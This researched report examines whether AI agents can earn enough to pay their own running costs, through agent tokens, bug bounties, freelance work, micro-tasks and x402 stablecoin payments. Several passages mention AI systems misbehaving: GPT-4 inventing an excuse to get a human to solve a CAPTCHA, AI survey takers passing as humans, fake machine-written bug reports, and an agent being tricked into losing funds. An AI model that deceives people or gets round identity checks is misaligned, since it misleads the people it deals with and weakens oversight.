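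Arkham (2024), a blockchain analysis company, recounts that the bot kept posting about a made-up religion based on a vulgar internet meme. An anonymous developer then created a token called GOAT on the Solana blockchain, and the bot endorsed it. Blockworks reported about a week later that GOAT's total market value had climbed to almost $300 million and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000.

According to BeInCrypto, the wallet's contents, including 1.93 million GOAT, reached $832,000 in value and then passed $1 million after several more donations. A million dollars would run the large example agent for five and a half years. The wallet held only about 0.2% of all GOAT, so most of the token's paper value belonged to other people. The Daily Dot quotes a viral post on X that missed this distinction and presented the token's entire value, then $150 million, as the AI's own success.

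Ayrey, not the bot, controlled the wallet. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reports that Ayrey planned to transfer it to a legal entity. Ayrey also personally owned 1.25 million GOAT, worth about 490,000 dollars, and said that none of it had been traded. Truth Terminal therefore had a gatekeeper who had a financial interest in its popularity.

Truth Terminal's wealth also depended heavily on human attention. After a spelling mistake in one of the bot's posts, GOAT fell by nearly 60% to 21 cents, which would have cut the value of the wallet's 1.93 million tokens to about 405,000 dollars. The price soon recovered to 39 cents. Yu and colleagues estimated that Truth Terminal managed only 17,485 dollars by the end of November 2025, though they may have missed some wallets because the project did not publish the addresses needed to check its trades.

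### Agents with their own tokens

Truth Terminal's success encouraged others to issue tokens for their agents. Issuing one is cheap. A launch website creates the token and usually sells it at a price that rises as more people buy. The creator can keep some tokens to sell later or collect a share of trading fees. Either way, the money comes from buyers, and most of them can profit only if others buy later at a higher price.

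The largest such project was ai16z, later renamed Eliza, which aimed to build an agent that would trade by itself with money raised through its token. The token's market value peaked at $2.7 billion in January 2025, but the project's treasury never held more than $23 million, and by the end of November 2025 it held about $139,000. The agent didn't necessarily trade badly, because Yu and colleagues still counted the treasury as profitable overall, and someone may have moved money out.

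Another agent, Axelrod, had a token worth $22.7 million at its peak but never had more than $2,244 under its management, enough to run the large example agent for four and a half days. Buyers were paying for a story about the agent, and the agent couldn't spend the token's market value.

It is unclear how much these agents did by themselves. Of ten prominent projects that Yu and colleagues examined, only three actively traded with pooled funds, and the researchers could not tell whether software or a person initiated the trades. Eliza's developers told the researchers that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight.

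Across 11 projects, about 62% of the 925,323 wallets that held such tokens lost money, and holders were down $191.7 million in total. The top 1% of the winners took 81.4% of all gains. The tokens fell by 93% on average from their peaks, compared with 54% for Solana's own coin. Yu and colleagues liken this pattern to the payoffs of pyramid schemes, but do not accuse the projects of planning it.

New tokens now attract much less money. In *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted 979 tokens linked to AI agents on 1 September 2026. The median token had a market value of $234,397, compared with $5.2 million for a smaller group in April 2025. This median overstates the value of a typical launch, because the count includes only tokens that still trade. One launch website, Virtuals, had hosted more than 17,000 agents by September 2025.

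An agent that kept a tenth of the median token would hold about 23,400 dollars on paper. Many blockchain exchanges trade from a pool of two assets and set the price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. If the pool holds 50,000 dollars' worth of each asset, selling the agent's whole share brings in about 16,000 dollars and cuts the token's price by more than half. That would still cover the small agent's costs for almost two years, but the large agent's for only a month. The agent would also have trouble doing this again, because buyers can see on the public ledger that it sold its own token.

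### Keeping the money

An agent that makes money can also lose it quickly. AIXBT, an agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets and has its own token, lost roughly 100,000 dollars to an attacker who tricked it. That money would have paid the small example agent's costs for 11 years.

Lobstar Wilde, an agent built on the OpenClaw software, mistakenly sent a tip in tokens worth $450,000 instead of $100, according to Marino and Juels, though selling the tokens might have brought in far less than that. Nobody had attacked the agent.

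Limits enforced outside the model can prevent such losses. In the 3,505-vault trial, the agents could buy and sell but could not withdraw funds or send them elsewhere, according to the same team's *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026). Software also rejected trades above a maximum size. These limits would probably have stopped the theft from AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde's mistake. But they did not prevent bad trades, and the median vault lost half its value.

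The vaults' owners supplied the money and kept the right to withdraw it, so they were gatekeepers as well as protectors. An agent without an owner could put its money in a smart contract with a daily spending limit. If the agent could raise the limit, an attacker could try to trick it into doing so, but if nobody could raise it, the agent might be unable to pay an urgent bill.

### Gatekeepers for traders and fundraisers

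An agent needs only a wallet and some coins for fees to start, but trading also requires capital, and attracting gifts requires an audience. Most agents find their audience on a social network, which can suspend their accounts. A suspension would hurt Truth Terminal or AIXBT far more than a bot that only trades, because the value of their tokens depends on people reading their posts.

An agent can earn money from trades on a blockchain exchange or donations from fans without anyone approving the transaction. A launch website can refuse to list a token, but an agent that can write a smart contract can issue one without the website. It would then have to find buyers itself, which is harder. In prediction markets, whoever decides whether an event happened can determine whether the agent gets paid.

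A stablecoin issuer can freeze any of its stablecoins that the agent holds, as in any other channel. Whoever controls the wallet's keys, as Ayrey did, can stop all spending without any company's help.

Spending is harder for an agent whose wealth is mostly in its own token. It must first sell the token for something that hosts and model providers accept, and the market may be too small to absorb the sale. An agent that raised money in ether or a stablecoin avoids that problem, but a host or model provider may still require an identity check.

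## Bounties, freelance jobs and micro-tasks

An agent without capital or fans can still look for paid work. Software owners pay strangers who find flaws in their code, small businesses hire freelancers they never meet, and researchers pay thousands of people to fill in surveys. Agents can now do much of this work, but most of it goes through platforms that ask workers to identify themselves.

| Kind of work | Who pays | Form of payment | Who judges the work | When identity comes up |
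|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties from crypto projects | The project with the flaw | Stablecoins or the project's own token | The project's developers | Before payout, if the project wants it |
| Bounties from other software owners | The owner, often through a platform | Bank transfer or similar | The owner's security team | Before the first payout, for tax |
| Freelance projects | A client | Platform balance, then bank transfer or similar | The client | At sign-up or soon after, and at withdrawal |
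| Micro-tasks | Researchers and AI companies | Small sums to a payment account | Automatic checks, then the buyer | Usually at sign-up |

### Rewards for reporting flaws

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a security flaw to the software's owner. In June 2025, an AI system built by the security company XBOW reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for many large firms, after submitting nearly 1,060 reports. The system found the flaws by itself, but XBOW held the account and its staff reviewed the reports before sending them. The ranking is therefore good evidence that an AI system can do the work, but not that it could collect the money without a company behind it.

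HackerOne requires a tax form with a legal name before it pays anyone. Many crypto projects offer bounties through Immunefi, where each project pays straight to a wallet and decides whether to require an identity (KYC) check first. In 2022 Wormhole, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, paid $10 million to a hacker publicly known only by a pseudonym.

A common rule on Immunefi sets the reward for the most serious flaws at 10% of the money at risk, up to a cap. Honest reporting then pays a tenth of what theft would. The 2025 scan of ordinary contracts found flaws worth $3,694 and cost $3,476 to run with GPT-5. At 10%, reporting those flaws would have earned about $369, for a loss of roughly $3,100. (The researchers couldn't reach either developer, so the real reward would have been zero.)

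A flaw that exposes $49,000, the median theft in CyberChainBench, would earn a bounty of $4,900. That would pay to run the small example agent for 204 days or the large one for almost ten. But only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so the agent, like a thief, has to reach it before its rivals do.

### The flood of machine-written reports

An AI agent can generate a report of a software flaw for almost no money, but checking it can take hours. If each report costs $1 to generate and a valid one earns $500, sending them is profitable as long as more than one in 500 is valid. If the software's maintainers spend an hour checking each report, they could spend nearly 500 hours for every real flaw.

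Something like this happened to curl, a program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. According to LWN, lead developer Daniel Stenberg tried several defences. He asked reporters to declare on a form whether they had used AI. Three or four did, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning reporters didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

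OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) also lists the platform Bugcrowd and the file-sharing project Nextcloud among those overwhelmed and notes that some organisations suspended their programmes.

Even then, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI reports that had led to fixes. Within a few months, the good reports had become a bigger burden than the bad ones. Stenberg calls this "high quality chaos" and dates its start to about March 2026. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that their quality was much higher than ever before.

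curl stopped paying bounties just before AI became good enough to earn them, so an agent that found a real flaw there in May would have earned nothing. The rise also shows that people weren't reporting only for the money, since reports kept coming after the bounties ended.

Valid reports can overload a bounty programme too, because somebody has to fix each flaw. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded pool that paid for reports of flaws in open-source software. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne did this because AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Google had stopped accepting AI-generated reports in its own open-source programme a month earlier.

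Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, depended on the pool and had no budget of its own, so it also stopped paying for reports, though it still accepts them. It has also introduced a requirement based on Signal, HackerOne's score for how a person's earlier reports turned out. Such requirements are awkward for an agent with a new account and no record, even though they don't involve a passport.

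### Paid open-source tasks

Some open-source projects offer money for a specific fix or feature and pay once a maintainer accepts the code. Programming skill is no longer much of an obstacle for AI agents. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which come from public open-source projects, according to the leaderboards of Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI.

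Every other agent can solve the same tasks. If ten equally good agents each spend $5 on a task that pays $40, they spend $50 in total to earn $40, an average loss of $1 each. The maintainer could also skip the bounty and give the task to a model directly.

### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects are more varied, and agents have been much worse at them. The best measure is the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built with Scale Labs. The researchers collected 550 finished projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelance platforms, and kept 240. Those 240 include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median pay was $200 and the median time for a person to finish was 11.5 hours, while the averages were $632.60 and 28.9 hours.

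The agent gets the client's original brief and files. Three trained reviewers then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects to a passing standard. Reviewers found poor quality in 45.6% of failed projects, and incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that stopped too early, in 35.7%.

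Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, holds the current record of 41.3%. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, takes the figure from Anthropic's comparisons. The table also shows what an agent could expect to earn per attempt if its chance of success doesn't depend on the price.

| When | Best agent | Automation rate | Expected pay, average project | Expected pay, median project |
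|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | $16 | $5 |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $32 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | $134 | $43 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 | $83 |

The record has doubled about every three months, but it can double only once more because no agent can complete more than 100% of the projects. Still, the 2.5% figure is no longer a good reason to dismiss self-funding agents, as it might have been a year ago.

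### Whether an accepted project pays

Qu and colleagues complain that few tests measure an agent's revenue and costs together. The RLI allows a rough estimate of both. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives spending limits of $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The researchers chose limits that most projects would not reach.

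An agent that spent the full $150 on every attempt would need to succeed at 75% of median projects to break even, or 24% of average ones. Fable 5 would have lost money on both. If Fable 5.2 costs the same to run, it would gain about $111 per average project and lose $67 per median one. Its costs are probably lower, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, which is less than its predecessor cost.

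The small example agent can't work this way, because $150 is more than six days of its budget. If its cheap model succeeded as often as GPT-5.5, at 6.3%, the agent would have to attempt about two median projects a day and spend no more than about $12 on each, a quarter of what GPT-5.5 had. The large example agent would break even at four average projects a day if its model were as good as Opus 5.5.

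An agent can improve its odds by choosing its jobs. Early successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. The Center for AI Safety also found that agents don't do worse on projects that take people longer. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can finish some coding jobs in minutes that take a person hours. An agent that finds enough jobs suited to it could do much better than you'd expect from its overall score.

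To choose well, though, the agent has to know when its own work is good. The researchers built an automatic judge from a leading model, and it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a malformed 3D model together with an attractive picture from an image generator. A reviewer would have to open the 3D file to catch the flaw. An agent with similar judgement might confidently deliver about three projects for every one that a client accepts.

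Clients leave ratings, so early failures make it harder to get later work. At a success rate of 41.3%, a new account has a 7% chance of succeeding on all of its first three projects.

The RLI also doesn't test whether an agent can find a customer, which the agents in Bottleneck Labs' trials failed to do. Agents don't have to win the jobs, and projects that need direct contact with the client are excluded. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent can do a whole profession. Hong's office tests, in which even Fable 5.2 fell short, fit this view.

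### Falling demand on Upwork

The freelance market that agents would enter is shrinking for low-priced work. According to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. More than half of the RLI's projects fall in that range. The data company Vollna counted over 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found fewer postings in 11 of 12 categories. Postings fell by 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking, and 20% in translation.

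The number of entry-level projects fell by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with a 19.1% fall across the whole market. These are the jobs a new account with no ratings would have the best chance of winning. They are disappearing because clients can do the work with a chatbot instead of hiring a freelancer or an agent.

Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while average income per contract fell by 13%, so total spending grew by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours than others on the site, but they can still pay less than they would have a year ago. Bigger projects are also harder for an unknown newcomer to get, and Huxiu reports that clients want an expert for almost half of the AI-related IT jobs.

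Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), they found that in the job categories most exposed to language models, a freelancer's profile, education, history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who gets hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This favours agents, because a newcomer who charges little has a somewhat better chance of being hired than before.

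Low costs give an agent an advantage only until other agents match them. If an attempt costs $50 and 41.3% of attempts succeed, each accepted project costs about $121 to produce. Competition between agents would push the price of a $200 job down towards $121, and at that price they would have nothing left to cover searching, bidding or a week with more failed attempts than usual.

### Micro-tasks and surveys

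Micro-tasks, such as labelling a picture, checking an address or answering a survey, take seconds or minutes and pay little. Kotaro Hara and colleagues found in 2018 that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the best-known marketplace, earned a median of about $2 an hour. Prolific, which supplies participants for academic studies, sets a minimum of $8 an hour.

At $2 an hour, the small example agent would need 12 hours of work a day at a human pace, and at $8 it would need three. The large example agent would need 62 hours a day even on Prolific, more than one account could plausibly do. The number of tasks depends on the price:

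| Pay per task | Tasks a day, small example agent | Tasks a day, large example agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 16 | 334 |
| $0.50 | 48 | 1,000 |
| $0.10 | 240 | 5,000 |
| $0.05 | 480 | 10,000 |

An AI agent's answers to sixteen surveys a day would probably pass as human. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI survey taker in 2025 that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Each completed survey cost about five cents in model fees, while a human participant typically earned $1.50. Westwood did not test whether a machine could open an account or withdraw the money.

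Each survey costs the small agent five cents to complete, so its $24 a day covers about 480 surveys. It breaks even on 16 surveys a day while they pay $1.50. If competition pushed the price down to five cents, it would have to complete all 480 to break even, and at any lower price it would lose money however many it did.

A buyer who is happy with a machine's answers can get them from a model for five cents. The buyer pays the other $1.45 for a human's opinion, so an agent that collects it is cheating the buyer. Micro-tasks differ in this way from most freelance work, where a client may not care who drew the logo. Platforms also have a strong reason to detect machines, because surveys full of invented people are worthless to their customers.

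Prolific asks for a government identity document at sign-up, and Mechanical Turk asks for tax and payment details. These checks establish that a real person opened the account, but not who does the work. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46% of the workers on a Mechanical Turk summarising task had used a language model. Their sample was small, and summarising is an obvious task to give a chatbot, so the share for other tasks may have been lower. Even so, an agent that got an account would compete with verified people who already use the same models.

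### When an agent hires a person

Agents can also hire people. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents pay people in cryptocurrency to run errands in the physical world. The agents that run Andon Labs' shop and café depend on human staff too.

An agent could hire a person to help with things it can't do alone, such as proving an identity. In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model, with some help from a researcher, asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker became suspicious and asked whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 made up an excuse, and the worker solved the puzzle.

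A person whose name is on an account has much more power than that. They can keep the money, close the account or go to the police. Investigators will also question them first. North Korean IT workers, who can't legally take American jobs, have relied on such helpers for years. One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies in a scheme that brought in over $17 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

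In that case, identity checks at hundreds of companies failed because a real person was willing to help, and the scheme ran for about three years. But it also left behind a house full of laptops and a person who could be arrested.

Help is also expensive for a small agent. The freelancers in the RLI earned about $22 an hour on average, so the small example agent's whole daily budget would buy a little over an hour of their time. A helper might accept a share of the income instead.

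### The platform account

For most of this work, an agent meets its first serious gatekeeper when it opens an account, long before it has cryptocurrency to take to an exchange. Upwork can ask a freelancer for an identity document and a video check, and can ask again later if something looks odd. The models that AISI tested in 2025 failed a simulated check of this kind.

The client decides whether the agent gets paid, but the platform can overrule that decision. On a fixed-price Upwork job, the client deposits the money in advance and releases it after approving the work. If the client complains or Upwork suspects a fake account, the money can stay in escrow. An agent whose account was suspended would lose its unpaid earnings and its ratings, and it couldn't transfer the ratings to another platform.

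Platforms hold earnings as ordinary money until the worker withdraws them, so the agent has no funds in a wallet to control before then. Withdrawing the money requires a bank or payment account in somebody's name.

A person with a verified account will therefore most likely let an agent do the work, as XBOW did openly on HackerOne. The platform's check then works as designed but has little effect on how much the agent earns. The person can cut off the agent's income at any time but has a financial interest in letting it continue.

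Crypto bounties without a KYC check are the main exception. The reward goes straight to the agent's wallet, often in a stablecoin, and nobody needs to know that a machine found the flaw. The project's developers still decide whether the report is valid and how much to pay for it. If they refuse to pay, an anonymous agent can complain to Immunefi but can't sue.

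## Selling services to other software for stablecoins

An agent can put a small service online, such as a search tool or a file converter, and charge other programs a fraction of a cent per use. It doesn't need an account on a freelance platform or a client to approve its work. Software has made well over a hundred million payments of this kind since 2025, but most of them moved money between linked wallets, and the typical seller earns a few dollars.

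### How x402 works

Web standards have reserved an error code, 402 "Payment Required", since the 1990s, but for decades there was no cheap way to make the payment. In May 2025 Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402, an open standard that puts the code to use. A purchase has five steps:

1. The buyer's program asks a server for something, such as today's wheat price.
2. The server replies with code 402, a price, the tokens it accepts and an address to pay.
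3. The buyer's wallet signs an authorisation that states the payer, recipient, amount and period of validity, plus a one-time number that prevents anyone from using it twice. The program repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
5. The server sends the wheat price.

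The seller needs only a blockchain address and a server. Because the facilitator pays the transaction fee, an agent with an empty wallet can start selling immediately. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone* explains that the buyer needs no account with the seller and no human approval. Card fees would be about thirty times the price of a one-cent purchase.

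Several rival standards are designed for customers who already have an account somewhere. Google's AP2 lets a merchant verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy things inside a chatbot conversation. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the card networks' existing fraud checks. The closest rival to x402 is MPP, from Stripe and Tempo, which handles small payments between machines in stablecoins or ordinary money. MPP settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026, according to Visa, which helped develop it.

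### Why the headline figures mislead

By the third quarter of 2026, Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the total was about 1,500 in mid-2025.

Estimates of total agent payments vary widely. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites $73 million over a year. A study commissioned by Visa found $15.0 million between May 2025 and April 2026, after removing payments that looked like tests or fake trading. The data company Bitquery put the total at $2.6 billion for August 2026 alone.

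Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reaches that figure by counting every USDC transfer that uses the same kind of signed authorisation as x402, including transfers by shops, trading services and others. A single contract that moves USDC between blockchains received 88% of the money, and Bitquery says almost none of the total came from AI agents.

Counting payments instead of dollars is also unreliable, because anyone can make millions of payments for almost nothing. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates that facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for 136.7 million payments on Base, or about a quarter of a cent each. People also have a reason to inflate the count, because public rankings list services by number of payments and some tokens attract buyers with a story of growing use. When the largest facilitator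 began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, daily payments fell by about 684,000.

### Following the money

Ling and colleagues studied $44.1 million of payments made on Base over the 280 days up to 23 June 2026 to find out whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets it came from. They traced who first funded the paying wallets, grouped wallets that had a common funder or suspiciously similar addresses, and followed the money after each payment. They then divided the payments into three classes.

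| Class | What the ledger shows | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money left it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Nearly all the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' original funder.

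Some of the internal payments may be for real services, since a company that manages wallets for many customers would also fund them all from one place and might sell services to those customers. Ling and colleagues therefore count the internal payments in their upper bound of $20.3 million for independent trade. Their lower bound is $187,861, the part of the unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 sellers.

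Even the lower bound could be too high. The researchers found no link between these buyers and sellers, but they acknowledge that the two could still be related.

### Telling agents from scripts

Even an independent buyer may not be an AI agent. The ledger records addresses, an amount and a signature, but not what kind of program signed. A script that buys a weather forecast every hour leaves the same record as an agent that decides each hour to buy one.

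The usual signs of fake trading don't help much either. Like fake customers, real agents are automated, pay the same tiny price again and again, and often get their money from a company that funds thousands of wallets.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a study for the analysis firm TRM Labs, tries to estimate the agents' share. It starts with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, made on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge excludes wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from only one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which leaves $25.62 million.

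Hodge then applied two tests for whether a payer is an agent. A payer passes the permissive test if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in amount. To pass the strict test, it must also have kept up this pattern for months and either bought from more than one seller or registered as an agent. The permissive test attributes 7.5% of the remaining money to agents, and the strict test attributes 0.6%.

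Both tests assume that an agent shops around while a script pays one price repeatedly. Hodge admits that this misses agents that do a single job and always buy from the same service. Varying prices can also make a script look like an agent. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid one address 13.2 million times in 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. The recipient has spent almost none of the money, and it is not publicly known whether the same person owns both the wallet and the address. Hodge's screen for bulk payments would probably have removed this pair.

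Ling and colleagues also found that customers of advertised services are much more active at some hours than at others, while wallets in the fictitious class pay at an almost constant rate day and night. The more convincing customers therefore seem to follow human routines, so an agent that worked around the clock without a sponsor would look more like the fake traffic.

### How many agents this market could support

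The small example agent costs $720 a month and the large one $15,000. The table shows how many of each the market could support if they received all of the money and had no other expenses.

| Estimate | Dollars a month | Small agents | Large agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge, spending by agents | 5,000 to 11,000 | 6 to 15 | 0 |
| Hodge, permissive test | about 120,000 | 166 | 8 |
| Ling and colleagues, lower bound | about 20,000 | 27 | 1 |
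| Ling and colleagues, upper bound | about 2.2 million | about 3,000 | about 145 |

Hodge doesn't say which test produced the first range, but it fits the strict test, which averages about $9,600 a month over 16 months. On that estimate, all the AI agents using x402 together spend less than it costs to run one large agent.

Hodge's figures are the right ones for judging claims about an economy of agents trading with each other. The figures from Ling and colleagues are a better guide to what an agent could earn, because it can sell to scripts as well as to other agents. Their upper bound would matter a great deal if it were close to the truth, but existing sellers already receive this money, and a newcomer would have to win customers from them or find new ones.

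### Two smaller counts and a more favourable reading

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an active market on Base, with 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 in the 30 days to early August 2026. The market had 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers, about five sellers for every buyer. The average seller received $7.58, about 1% of what the small example agent needs in a month.

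Jin and colleagues did not check whether buyers and sellers were connected. The wallet that Bitquery found started buying in mid-July and, at its average rate, would account for roughly 40% of the payments Jin and colleagues counted.

Shen and colleagues counted only payments made through one contract on Base, and found 432,913 of them, worth $130,171, up to 1 September 2026. Most of that value came from one day in December 2025, when a chain of wallets passed the same money along and each transfer added to the total. The busiest month was March 2026, but its 240,098 payments were worth only $326 in total, enough to run the small example agent for two weeks. By August the monthly count had fallen to 1,098. Some buyers may have moved to other ways of using x402, which this count leaves out.

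Chainalysis is much more optimistic. According to Grigera Naón, the median time between a new wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis concludes that developers now rely on these payments for regular work, and its head of research expects exponential growth.

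Developers who keep refilling an agent's wallet probably find its purchases useful. But the refills are evidence that agents have sponsors, and they don't show that agents could manage without them. The linked groups that Ling and colleagues found could also produce quick spending and repeated deposits.

The size of the typical payment is also a poor guide to which payments make up most of the value. More than 87% of the payments were below ten cents, but payments above one dollar made up 95% of the value in an earlier Chainalysis report, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

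### What an agent could sell

The largest category of purchases is model inference, followed by data and search, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a summary of Chainalysis's findings. Agents also pay for tools that check code for security flaws. The large example agent could use its spare GPU time to sell inference. The small one buys its own inference from a provider, so it would have to add something that customers can't get from the provider directly.

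The median payment on Base in August was 0.6 cents. At that price, the small agent would need 4,000 sales a day to cover its costs and the large one about 83,000, not counting the cost of producing the answers. Bitquery estimates that the network fee is about a fifth of a typical payment. If facilitators passed the fee on to sellers, the small agent would need 5,000 sales a day.

Few sellers come near this. Bitquery counted 54,383 sellers on Base in August, and the median seller took in $2.50. Fewer than 6% of July's sellers sold anything in August. Of the 95 sellers that received at least 1,000 payments in July, however, 92 were still selling a month later. An agent could conceivably join this small group, but nobody has shown that any seller in it is an agent that pays its own costs.

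Offering more services doesn't seem to help sellers earn more. Ling and colleagues found 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue, but these used only 811 payment addresses. Two of the addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had together earned about $2,234, or 11 cents per listing. Of the 624 addresses that had received any payment, the median had earned $3.96 in total, and only 97 had earned $100 or more. AI agents can write thousands of small services cheaply, but finding customers is harder, as it was in Bottleneck Labs' trials.

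A buyer may try an unknown seller when the most it can lose is half a cent. It can test ten wheat-price services for five cents and keep using the best one. A $50 job would warrant some protection for the buyer.

One option is escrow, as in the Agent Commerce Protocol from the launch website Virtuals. The buyer's money goes into a shared contract, which pays the seller, minus fees, after the work is accepted and refunds the buyer if the job fails or expires. An independent evaluator may judge the work first, which makes it easier to trust a stranger but gives someone else a say in whether the agent gets paid.

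### Agent registries

A buyer can also look up the seller's record. ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents, started on Ethereum in January 2026. An identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing its services, and a reputation registry stores customer ratings. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working registry for these checks on the three blockchains it covered.

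Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 agent registrations on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026, but most of the entries that Xiong and colleagues examined in May were placeholders. Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on Binance's chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service.

The ratings are even less useful. On each chain, at least 98.7% of them came without evidence that the reviewer had paid for anything or given the agent a task. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that x402 uses. Xiong and colleagues suspect that coordinated groups ran most of the reviewers' accounts on all three chains. Removing the suspect ratings would leave 87% of the rated agents on Base with none.

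An honest new agent therefore gains little from a good rating, because buyers have no reason to believe it. Among the agents on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median agent had received 70 cents and the mean was $16.74. These amounts may be too low, because the researchers had to leave out escrow payments and wallets shared by several agents.

### Making an owner answer for an agent

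The owner of a registry entry is only another blockchain address. People can declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge reports that most don't. Visa points out that the law hasn't settled who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing. It could be the user, the merchant, the model's developer or the platform the agent ran on.

Shen and colleagues suggest making registration costly. An agent's owner could post a bond, a deposit forfeited for misconduct, or reviewers could be required to prove that they are real people. A bond would give cheated customers something to claim, but a successful agent could pay it from its own earnings. Proof of personhood is harder for an agent to supply by itself, but it may show only that some human is involved, not which one. People can also lend their identities to agents, as they can lend freelance accounts.

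Under AP2, the user signs a mandate that limits what the agent may buy, so the merchant can connect the purchase to a customer. An agent without a sponsor would have no real user to sign one. But a merchant that charges half a cent to look up the price of wheat has little reason to demand a mandate, because it already has a payment that the buyer can't reverse.

Developers have been slow to adopt even simpler controls. Two Ethereum standards let an owner give an agent limited spending powers and revoke them later. Shen and colleagues found references to either standard in only 2 of 560 code repositories for blockchain agents. Most agents still use an ordinary key or their operator's wallet.

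### Facilitators and other gatekeepers

Nobody has to approve an agent's wallet, but the agent needs a server to start selling, and a hosting company can refuse it or shut it down. Coinbase can also leave the agent out of the catalogue, which would make it harder for customers to find but wouldn't stop them from paying it.

The facilitator is the main chokepoint when the agent earns money. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports that three facilitators handled 71% of payments in mid-May 2026, led by Coinbase's at 32.7%. In August, a single system with 20 wallets relayed nine in ten payments on Base, according to Bitquery, which couldn't identify the operator.

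An agent could therefore lose many customers if a large facilitator refused to deal with it. But Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base, and the underlying payment method is open to anyone, so one refusal wouldn't necessarily keep the agent out of the market.

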